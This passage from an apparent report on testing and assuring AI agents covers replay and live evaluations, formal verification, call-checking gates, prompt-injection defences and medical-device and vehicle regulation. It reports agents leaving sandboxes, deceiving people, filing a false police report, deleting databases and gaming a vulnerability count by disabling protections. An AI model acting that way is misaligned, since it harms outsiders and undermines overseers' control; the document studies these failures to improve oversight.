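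The simulated tools can make a replay artificial, which using a real transcript was supposed to prevent. A response may arrive too quickly or contradict something on an earlier page. Anthropic also used language models to grade the replays, and it trusts comparisons between edited and unedited versions more than the absolute rates. Replays are therefore better for explaining a known failure than for predicting how often it will happen. They also need a transcript to start from, which doesn't exist for an unforeseen failure.

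Which situations a test covers can matter more than how realistic each one is. Before the incidents, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. But in the September evaluations, it was the most willing of the tested models to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders.

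### Testing in live settings

Testers can also give up the simulation and let the agent work in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose five dimensions for recognising evaluations of this kind:

- **Openness:** the agent works with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** the task has many dependent steps and would take a person days or weeks.
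- **Number of tasks:** there are few enough for evaluators to inspect each one closely.
- **Human intervention:** people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** evaluators read the agent's logs in depth and don't rely on a single score.

No single dimension decides the matter. A long task in a sandbox can qualify if it fits the overall pattern.

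The researchers tried the approach by having an agent develop a simple iPhone application and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the software, write a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and wait for the review. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where some credentials were. The test cost about $1,000, 97.5 percent of it spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent gave Apple a fictional phone number, which a programming benchmark would probably have missed because it wouldn't have included a form asking for a phone number.

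These tests are much closer to real use, but they are hard to repeat. Live services change, and a later agent may find an earlier agent's solution online. With only a few runs, chance variation can exceed the difference between two models. The permitted interventions make it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone, and its logs can be too long for anyone to find every error. Kapoor and colleagues designed the method mainly to discover what agents can do at their best, and they present it as a complement to benchmarks. One success in the App Store can show that an agent has a capability, but we learn almost nothing about how rare harm is from one run without any.

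Even in a live setting, an agent may think it is in a simulation. AISI's July tests used the real internet, but Mythos 5 still described the people it was deceiving as part of the exercise. The task was a hacking challenge, which may have made the setting seem simulated. An agent given an ordinary job, such as maintaining a small working website, would have fewer reasons to make that mistake.

Live tasks also pose risks to people who never agreed to take part. Brinsa describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a false witness report through a Philadelphia police form. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but didn't mention forms in general. A spam filter caught the report before it reached investigators.

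Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs and real-time monitoring, and they told Apple their results four weeks before publication. For tests of harmful behaviour, evaluators could use real services that they own, with maintainers or customers who have agreed to take part. This would protect outsiders as long as the agent stayed within those services, so evaluators would still need to block access to everything else. Each block makes the test differ further from ordinary use, in a way the agent may notice. Anthropic reports that AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

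## What can be proved instead of tested

Replays, simulations and live trials test only a sample of what an agent might do. A mathematical proof can cover every case within its model of the system, including cases nobody thought to test. This method, called formal verification, has three parts: the model, a specification that states exactly what must hold, and a proof that the model always meets the specification.

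### A proof about three database servers

In the patching example, the database stops accepting orders if two of its three servers are down. A simple model treats each server as either ready or down, which gives eight possible states. The specification is that at most one server is down at a time. Suppose the control software permits a restart only when all three servers are ready and counts a restarting server as down until it has fully recovered.

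At the start, no server is down. The only possible event is a restart, which takes one server down. The software then blocks all other restarts, so the next event can only be that server's recovery, which leaves no server down. Two servers can therefore never be down at once, whatever the agent requests and however long it runs. The same argument works for a cluster of 30 servers, which has more than a billion possible states. By comparison, 300 test runs without a failure support only the claim that fewer than 1 percent of runs fail.

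However, this model leaves out crashes. If a server can fail by itself, B may crash while A is restarting, and no control software can prevent that. An engineer could prove only a weaker statement, that the agent never restarts a server while another is down. An engineer who forgot about crashes would have a valid proof of the stronger statement, but the database could still stop.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

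Some researchers have argued from Rice's theorem (1953) that AI systems are unverifiable. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine whether any given program has it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose, for example, that a procedure could always detect whether a program outputs a delete command for at least one input. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X in isolation and then, if X stops, outputs a delete command. The new program would output a delete command exactly when X stops, so we could use the procedure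 to decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this reasoning to a judge that labels an AI model's outputs as acceptable or not. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends it to agents that interact with their surroundings. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that the reasoning applies less widely. Using a different formalism, he finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral.

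Even if Fox is wrong, the theorem doesn't settle whether a company can verify its patching agent. It rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but the company needs to verify only one agent and can choose how to build it. The control software for the three servers is also a program, and its proof took a paragraph. The theorem also doesn't rule out a verifier that rejects every program it can't prove safe, though such a verifier will reject some safe programs.

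The theorem also does not apply to a system with fixed limits on its memory and run length, because someone could in principle check every possible run. In practice there are too many runs to check. If an agent makes 4,000 tool calls and each can return only two results, the number of possible sequences of results has more than 1,200 digits. The practical obstacles are therefore the size of the agent's model and the difficulty of describing its surroundings.

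### The guaranteed safe AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal verification to powerful AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

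The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read and check. A standard set of tests is at level 2 and automated red teaming is at level 4. The authors think strong guarantees require level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least calculate how much of the state space it has not yet covered.

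Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the common objection that the world is too complex to model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even a small ε therefore adds up over a long run. The proof rules out errors in the plan, but the model can still be wrong, and ε has to be estimated from experience.

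They also argue that any AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This may be true of deliberate, complicated plans, but it has little bearing on accidents like the deleted test folder, where the agent did harm because its model of the files was wrong.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a world model need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the actual temperature. If the specification holds for everything such a model allows, it also holds for what really happens. But a very cautious model may allow too much. For example, if any database server might fail at any moment, the verifier can't guarantee that the database will survive a single restart.

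Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, doubts that useful models of this kind are feasible. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter asked how anyone would model human psychology this way. An agent that writes to people, as Mythos 5 did to a software maintainer, would need such a model if the specification covered the effects of its messages.

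"Harm" is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the term is vague, with disputed cases, and that a measurable substitute may stop matching it once an AI optimises for the substitute. For example, if a company measures harm by counting open vulnerabilities, its agent might lower the count by switching off protection software to install a patch. But Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what is wanted, and that narrower specifications are often sufficient.

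The dispute over machines that synthesise DNA illustrates the difference. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that modelling the relevant biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied under Ammann's post that nobody was proposing to have software determine which sequences are dangerous. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would verifiably block all others. Using a list avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection, but the 2024 paper also describes an agent that would need a model of the biology to calculate whether a new sequence's risk stays below a limit.

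Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Much of the danger from a patching agent, though, comes from its actions on software, which engineers can restrict and record. Most measured progress since 2024 has been on such restrictions.

### Checking each action before it happens

Omohundro's gatekeeper doesn't require anyone to understand the AI model. The model can propose anything, but the harness carries out a tool call only after a separate program, the gate, has checked it. The gate can be small enough to verify, and it only has to decide whether the next call would break a rule, not predict what the agent will do later.

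For the patching agent, the gate receives the proposed call c (the tool, the server and the command) and a set of current facts x. It takes these facts from the clock, the cluster's status and the backup records, which the agent must not be able to edit. It then evaluates three rules:

allow(c) = R₁(c, x) and R₂(c, x) and R₃(c, x)

| Rule | Facts the gate needs | Condition for allowing the call |
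|---|---|---|
| R₁: at most one node of a cluster down at a time | Members of the cluster, their status, and a lock that only one restart can hold | All other nodes are ready and the lock is free. The gate holds the lock until the restarted node has recovered. |
| R₂: no change outside the maintenance window | Current time, the window, and the longest time the change can take | The change would both start and finish inside the window. |
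| R₃: a tested backup exists before any change | Times of backups, trial restores and earlier changes | A backup made since the last change to this server has passed a trial restore. |

Suppose the agent asks to restart server B at 02:10 on Sunday. The window is open until 05:00, a restart takes at most 30 minutes, and B's latest backup has passed its trial restore. Server A is responding but is still copying the changes it missed, so its status is "recovering". R₂ and R₃ hold, but R₁ doesn't, so the gate blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. At 02:35, A has caught up, and the gate allows the same request. If two processes request a restart in the same second, only one gets the lock. If the gate can't read a server's status, it has to block the call, because otherwise a faulty sensor would disable the rule.

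The proof about the cluster now applies to the agent, whichever model the company uses, but only if every change goes through the gate. If the agent can run a script, the gate may check only the harmless-looking request to start the script and not the restart inside it. If the agent finds an administrator's password, it may be able to log in to a server directly. Whoever grants the agent's permissions therefore has to make the servers accept changes only from the gate. The company also has to keep the list of cluster members correct, since R₁ doesn't protect a server missing from it.

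Some harmful actions pass all three rules. On Saturday night, the agent restarts the payroll server while the monthly job is running. The server belongs to no cluster, the window is open and the backup is good, but half the salaries go unpaid. On another server with a fresh, tested backup, the agent turns off a firewall that is blocking a patch download, which exposes the server to attackers. The company could add a rule for each case once someone thought of it. The gate guarantees that the agent will never break the listed rules, but choosing those rules takes the same foresight as writing a checklist.

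An agent that does nothing would also satisfy all three rules, so researchers who test gates have to measure completed tasks as well as violations.

### Violations and completed tasks

Several systems from 2026 use gates of this kind on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written company policies. The airline's policy, for example, forbids cancelling a booking after one of its flights has been flown. The booking tool doesn't enforce such rules, so an agent can break them without getting an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78 percent of failures by an agent running on a cheap model produced no tool error. With four hand-written gates, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded on 42.0 percent of tasks, up from 29.6 percent. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 of 50 tasks where a gate blocked an action.

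Writing such rules by hand takes work, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model extract them from the written policy. Some of the extracted rules were unusable. For example, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could proceed. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13 percent for the shop.

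Other rules were well formed but wrong. On a separate set of development tasks, one rule would have refused 95.9 percent of a tool's calls in successful runs. The researchers found the error by replaying the rules over old transcripts, so they still needed tests to check what their gate enforced.

With the finished gate, the share of state-changing calls that violated the airline's policy fell from 66.3 percent (234 of 353) to 2.6 percent (3 of 116), while the number of compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, violations fell from 359 to 2 and compliant calls from 54 to 26, yet the agent completed more tasks. In the retail tasks, the share of calls that violated the policy fell from 30.8 percent to 6.9 percent. Violations can remain because the gate enforces the extracted rules, while the researchers counted breaches of a separate reference version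 of the policy.

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against prompt injection in simulated banking tasks, where it cut the attackers' success rate from 46.5 percent to zero. Task success without an attack fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent, though with only 16 tasks this could be chance. One cause of lost work was a rule that allows payments only to recipients the user has named or already paid. It stopped the attackers' transfers, but it also blocked a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. In 8 of 288 attack cases, the gate let the agent make the payment that the attacker had asked for, but to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

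*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover the lost work by verifying the agent's whole plan before it starts. The agent writes its plan in a small formal language, including the conditions for each branch. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules and that none gets stuck. If the proof fails, the agent revises the plan, up to eight times. During the run, a monitor checks each tool call against the rules, and if it blocks a call, the plan provides an alternative.

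The researchers tested four models on 207 tasks and found no rule violations with SOTERIA. The strongest of the four, Claude Opus 4.6, had these results:

| Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed without checks or violations | Completed with SOTERIA, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and command line (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

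In the customer-service tasks, the verified plans more than made up for what the monitor blocked. The last row is closer to the patching job. In those tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 8 instead of 13, although only 5 of the 13 were free of violations. The cost per airline task rose from about 32 to 80 cents, while the cost of the file tasks fell by more than half.

The absence of violations comes mainly from the monitor. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another, because an agent can depart from its plan. Adding the monitor brought both to zero. The zero counts cover only the rules the monitor enforces. The researchers wrote 24 to 41 rules for each benchmark, which took a few hours. They corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, but a company can't audit the results of work its agent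 hasn't done yet. The proofs also assume that each tool behaves as described. If a tool returns something that contradicts its description, SOTERIA stops the run because the proof is no longer reliable.

A plan is most useful for steps that the agent must not skip. *MANTRA* (2026), which uses a logic solver to validate its tests of policy compliance, attributes 76 percent of failures to missing calls or related omissions. Calls in the wrong order were rare. A gate can block a change until the agent has made the required check. But it can't make the agent run a scan after the last patch, because there is no later call to block. SOTERIA requires such steps on every path to completion and checks for unfinished ones at the end.

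### Certificates from simulated tests

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) use formal descriptions to generate tests instead of proofs. They derive an "operational envelope" from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. The envelope defines the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, legal rules and degree of autonomy. Software then generates scenarios for each rule, including cases just above and below any numerical threshold, and a language model judges the agent's responses.

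The result would be a signed Trust Certificate. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of the scenarios is approved, one that passes 80 to 95 percent needs a person's approval, and the system blocks anything lower. The signature covers a specific version of the agent's code, model and ontology, so changing any of them invalidates the certificate. This addresses one weakness of ordinary certificates, which is that the product may have changed since it was tested.

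In a pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of generating scenarios for fintech, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and for banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each method produced three sets of 30 scenarios for each of these five settings, or 1,800 scenarios in all. The researchers checked the scenarios against 125 legal requirements and 25 faults they had deliberately put into agents.

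The ontology-based scenarios covered 48.3 percent of the requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for scenarios built around invented user types. The advantage over giving a model only the agent's role and industry (41 percent) was not statistically significant. The advantage over invented user types remained when two other models generated the scenarios. The ontology did not help to find faults. Its scenarios exposed 40 percent of them when run, the lowest of the four methods, though the differences could be due to chance.

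The certificate is therefore still mostly a design. It requires scenarios that cover 95 percent of the applicable rules, about twice the share covered in the pilot, and no agent in the study reached the pass mark for approval. The paper describes the pass marks as illustrative. An overall pass rate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are, so an agent could delete a database in 1 scenario out of 20 and still be approved. Even a perfect score on 30 scenarios would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, and only if the scenarios resembled real use.

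The evidence has other weaknesses. The same Claude model generated the main set of scenarios and judged them, and one person designed both the ontology and the list of legal requirements. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

Simulation can nevertheless find errors that a gate would miss. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in a trial alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a conversion rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulated tests exposed the faulty conversion, whereas a gate with the rule "never accept a customer who matches the list" would have let both through because the search found no match.

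## How medical devices are approved, and what carries over to agents

Medical regulators, like people who write pre-release checklists, can't foresee every case, because no trial can include every patient and hospital that will later use a device. They therefore limit what the maker may claim, ask for evidence about that claim, and collect reports of harm after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied this approach to many AI products. Its list of AI-enabled devices grew from fewer than 700 in 2023 to 1,247 in August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

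### Three routes to the US market

A review starts from the device's intended use, which also determines whether the product is a medical device. This covers software that looks for tumours in scans but not software that only books appointments. The maker then states the indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients the device is for. The FDA sorts devices into three classes: low risk (Class I), moderate risk (Class II) and high risk (Class III). Makers can sell most Class I devices, such as bandages, without applying to the FDA first. Other devices generally need to take one of three routes.

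The most common route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. These data often come from laboratory tests or stored patient records. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that nearly all AI-enabled devices took this route, and that it does not require prospective testing on people.

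De Novo classification is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. With nothing to compare the device to, the maker has to show directly that there is reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness, often with clinical data. The FDA can set special controls, which are requirements for every device of that type, such as a particular performance test. Makers of later devices can use the device as a predicate.

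Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval. The maker must provide scientific evidence about the device itself, usually from clinical trials, and the FDA must refuse approval if the manufacturing doesn't meet its quality rules. Premarket approval and the De Novo route both require evidence that a device is good enough in its own right, whereas a 510(k) establishes that it is about as good as an earlier device.

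The European Union has no central agency that approves devices. For all but the lowest-risk products, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, which also checks the maker's quality system. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 limited each certificate to five years, whereas an FDA clearance has no expiry date.

### Changes agreed in advance

A maker normally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for makers of AI products, who may want to retrain them often. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in advance and get permission for them when the device itself is authorized. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

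In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the final guidance for AI-enabled devices, the agency recommends a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes pass marks chosen in advance.
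- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

The FDA wants a small number of specific, testable changes, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The maker has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Without the comparison to the original, if each version could be 1 percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by 10 points without any of them failing. The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts.

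One of the FDA's examples is software that checks hospital patients' chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. It moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to find more of the misplaced tubes, and add new X-ray machines if performance on them is statistically equivalent.

Suppose the original software flags 85 percent of misplaced tubes, and the plan requires the whole 95 percent interval for a new version's detection rate to be above 90 percent. The maker retrains the model and tests it on X-rays that were not used for training. The new version flags 372 of 400 misplaced tubes, or 93 percent, with an interval of about 90.1 to 95.1 percent. If false alarms also stay within their limit, the maker can release the update without asking the FDA again. If the new version had flagged only 368 tubes, the interval would have started at about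 88.9 percent, and the maker would have had to record the failure and keep the old version.

Now suppose the maker uses the same images to train the software to detect a collapsed lung, and the software does this as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes. Under the FDA's guidance, this change needs a new application. The plan contained no test method or pass mark for the new function, so nobody has reviewed what counts as good enough.

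A listed change can also need a new application if the maker departs from the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A maker that releases such a change without a new application is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which the FDA can seize. The EU AI Act also distinguishes between foreseen and unforeseen changes, through its concept of substantial modification.

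### What recalls say about the review

A recall for a fault that was already present at clearance means that premarket review did not fully predict how the device would perform in hospitals. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent) a total of 182 times, including 109 recalls for errors in diagnosis or measurement. In the United States, a recall can be a repair or a corrected instruction as well as a withdrawal.

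About 3.4 percent of devices were recalled within a year of clearance, and 8.2 percent within five years. About 43 percent of the recalls came in that first year, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

Lee and colleagues also used the FDA's public summaries to check whether each device had any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if makers recalled 3 percent of validated devices, they would recall about 8 percent of the others. Among recalled devices, 40 percent of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 77.7 percent from established public companies and 96.9 percent from smaller public ones. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices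 had not undergone clinical trials.

The link is less certain in Ren, Fraser and colleagues' *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43 (4.8 percent), after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The two studies draw on largely the same devices, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

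Neither study can show that clinical trials would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip validation may also be less careful in other ways. The first study found that publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and it suggests that investors' pressure for fast launches may be a reason. But a large company may also have more units in use, so more people could notice a fault, and the analysis did not adjust for the number of units. A device may also have no recall because its errors went unnoticed. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls, so some repaired faults are missing.

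Field reports may be a better warning of problems than the premarket file. Ren and colleagues found that devices flagged by a tool that monitors problems after sale had about 4.3 times the recall rate of other devices, although the interval was wide (1.01 to 13.10). Part of this association is circular, because the same fault can cause both the reports and the recall.

A low recall rate is some evidence in favour of the approval system. But most of the devices had a narrow use, and many of their faults were discovered only in the first year of use with real patients.

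### The FDA on generative and agentic AI

Generative AI fits the three routes less well, because users can ask it almost anything and the same question can produce different answers. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives the agency outside advice, discussed how to evaluate such devices at its first meeting in November 2024. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative AI for mental health. Around that time, the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara noted that none of the more than 1,200 FDA-authorised AI devices was for mental health.

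In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to produce the main guidance. Meanwhile, companies have to decide whether to apply without knowing what evidence the FDA will want. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that no one really wants to be the test case.

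The paper proposes rating risk on two scales. The first is how severe the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The second is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of this second scale: giving information without directing anyone, directing a person's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each combination would require, or how the scales relate to the three existing classes.

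The FDA is considering an approach to evidence modelled on how doctors qualify, with exams, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety, then have to perform well in a more realistic setting. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software processes live cases but nobody uses its answers for treatment. Others include simulated patients and prospective studies. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency may compare some devices with qualified clinicians who do the same task.

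Lenz argues that a pass mark should follow from the device's design requirements, and that the paper doesn't discuss how a maker should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary and whose behaviour may keep changing. She thinks this question should be addressed before tests are chosen.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the maker promises thorough monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

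Many of these devices would run on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product. Model developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about the model, which device makers could cite. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA also asks how device makers can detect and respond to updates to the underlying model.

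The paper discusses agents in their own section but sets out no separate rules for them. According to Covington, the FDA says that some agents may fall outside device regulation while others could qualify as devices, and it asks whether these need additional evaluation and oversight. Companies are already building such products, including UpDoc, which uses agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits. Its chief executive praised the paper in MedTech Dive.

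### An X-ray reader and a patching agent

The feeding-tube software shows which conditions can make a modest premarket test informative for a medical device, and which of them are missing for an agent with a broad goal.

| | Feeding-tube software | Agent told to patch a network |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Chest X-rays of hospital patients, from listed machines | Any server, tool or obstacle that the agent meets |
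| Output | A flag on an image | Thousands of tool calls, and sometimes new scripts |
| Measurable outcome | Whether the tube is misplaced | Open vulnerabilities, plus any damage anywhere in the network |
| Person in between | A radiologist, who reads the image | None by default |
| Direct result of a missed case or wrong step | The image waits longer in the queue | An outage, a security hole or lost data |

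When a device has a narrow indication, its maker knows where to find test cases. Hospitals have archives of chest X-rays, and specialists can agree on where the tube is in each one. The result will not hold for every hospital, but an evaluator can at least ask which patients and machines the sample left out. There is no comparable archive of cases for testing the patching agent.

The device's outcome is also easier to measure. Its main failure is not flagging a misplaced tube, which can be fully measured by a single miss rate, such as 7 percent. The patching agent can lower its count of open vulnerabilities by harmful means, so its test also needs a list of everything that should not have happened.

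Because a radiologist also reads the images, a software error usually results only in lost time. But radiologists who come to trust the flags may read unflagged images less carefully, and a test of the software alone would not detect that. Ren and colleagues estimated that the recall rate was 3.3 times as high for devices with reports of incorrect use, though again with a wide interval (0.97 to 10.71).

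Shadow deployment, one of the most realistic tests on the FDA's list, also works much better for the X-ray reader than for the patching agent. The reader's flag on one image doesn't affect the next image, so it can process a month of live cases exactly as it would in normal use. If the patching agent proposes to restart a server and nobody does, its next observation comes from a network without the restart, and from then on the agent is working in a situation it would not have met in normal use.

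A company could supply some of what is missing by restricting the agent to one group of web servers, defining success as "new version running and service responding", and having an engineer approve every restart. The tests would then be far more informative, but the product would do much less than patch the network by itself.

### What carries over

The practice of approving a bounded claim carries over most easily. The maker of a patching agent could make a claim specific enough to test, such as that the agent installs signed patches on web servers with spare capacity, one at a time, within a set maintenance window. However, a medical indication mainly restricts what the maker may advertise, and doctors in the United States can generally use a device for other purposes. An agent's customer can just as easily type a broader instruction. The limit would therefore have to be built into the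 agent's permissions, as with the gate that checks each call, so that the agent cannot act outside the tested claim. An automated vehicle's operational design domain has a similar purpose.

Makers could also agree on changes in advance. A plan might allow a new model version if it completes at least as many tasks as both the original and the previous version and takes no forbidden action in 3,000 runs. Access to database servers would be outside the plan, like the collapsed-lung function, even if the agent handled them well in the maker's own tests. The maker would have to stop its model supplier from changing the model without notice, and would also have to deal with changes that happen during use. The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for the updates. For an agent, those boundaries would have to cover what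 it stores in memory and any scripts it writes.

Mandatory reporting would fill a gap in the evidence about agents. US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, and the FDA publishes these reports. But the public learned of the deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS only because customers chose to talk about them. A similar rule for agents could cover any irreversible action outside the authorised scope, even if somebody restored the data. Reports alone don't give a failure rate, but a company that hosts its own agent could calculate one because it can count the runs.

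Recall is in one way easier for agents than for devices. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it from every customer within minutes, whereas 59 percent of the device recalls that Lee and colleagues examined were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. But withdrawing an agent doesn't restore the data it deleted, and stopping it on Saturday night could leave half a network unpatched. If customers run the model on their own computers, the maker may be unable to switch it off. The maker also needs to know which combination of model, harness and permissions each customer has. For many kinds of device, the FDA handles the equivalent problem by requiring a new identifier for each new version.

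### The cost of reviewing first

Critics can argue that applying premarket review to agents would bring its faults along with its protections. Premarket review is expensive. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA's standard fee was about $24,000 for a 510(k) and $540,000 for a premarket approval application, excluding the cost of any trial. Review can also be slow and unpredictable. The law firm DLA Piper reports that FDA staff cuts in 2025 delayed product reviews, and that some companies faced significant changes in regulatory decisions during review.

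Delay matters more for agents because developers replace them quickly. Anthropic had released two successors to Mythos 5 by November 2026, so a review lasting several months could end with the approval of an obsolete model. Meanwhile, customers would use older agents, which may be less safe, or leave vulnerabilities open for longer. A change plan reduces this problem for small updates, but a new model with new abilities is hard to describe in advance, and review would be most useful for that kind of update.

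The 510(k) route is faster because it relies on a new device's resemblance to an earlier one, its predicate, but small losses in performance can add up over successive devices. Under the rules for change plans, a maker must compare a new device with the predicate as it was before any planned changes. But once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, that version can become a predicate. If each generation could be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the fifth successor could be 10 points less sensitive than the first device. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting this kind of risk with prospective testing, or with temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

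Resemblance would be an even weaker basis for clearing agents, because two models with similar test results can behave very differently in situations the tests did not cover. Before the incidents of 2026, for example, a reviewer could have cleared Mythos 5 because its behavioural test results resembled those of Opus 4.8.

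## How vehicles are approved, and what carries over to agents

Regulators have approved cars for decades, even though nobody can list every situation a car will meet on the road. They tested the machine and relied on a licensed driver to handle those situations. Driverless cars have no driver, so regulators need other evidence that the vehicle will act safely by itself. A company needs the same kind of evidence about an agent.

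### Approval before sale and self-certification

In the European Union, an approval authority has to test and approve a new type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, a system called type approval. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this with self-certification in the United States, where the maker declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards and starts selling it. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall.

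A US vehicle maker certifies only what the standards cover. Federal law requires each standard to be specific and objective, so a maker can run the test itself and expect the same result as the regulator. But as of March 2026, according to Sidley, no federal regulation covered automated driving systems. A driverless car with compliant brakes, lights and seat belts could go into service without federal approval of how it drives, although some states, including California, require permits.

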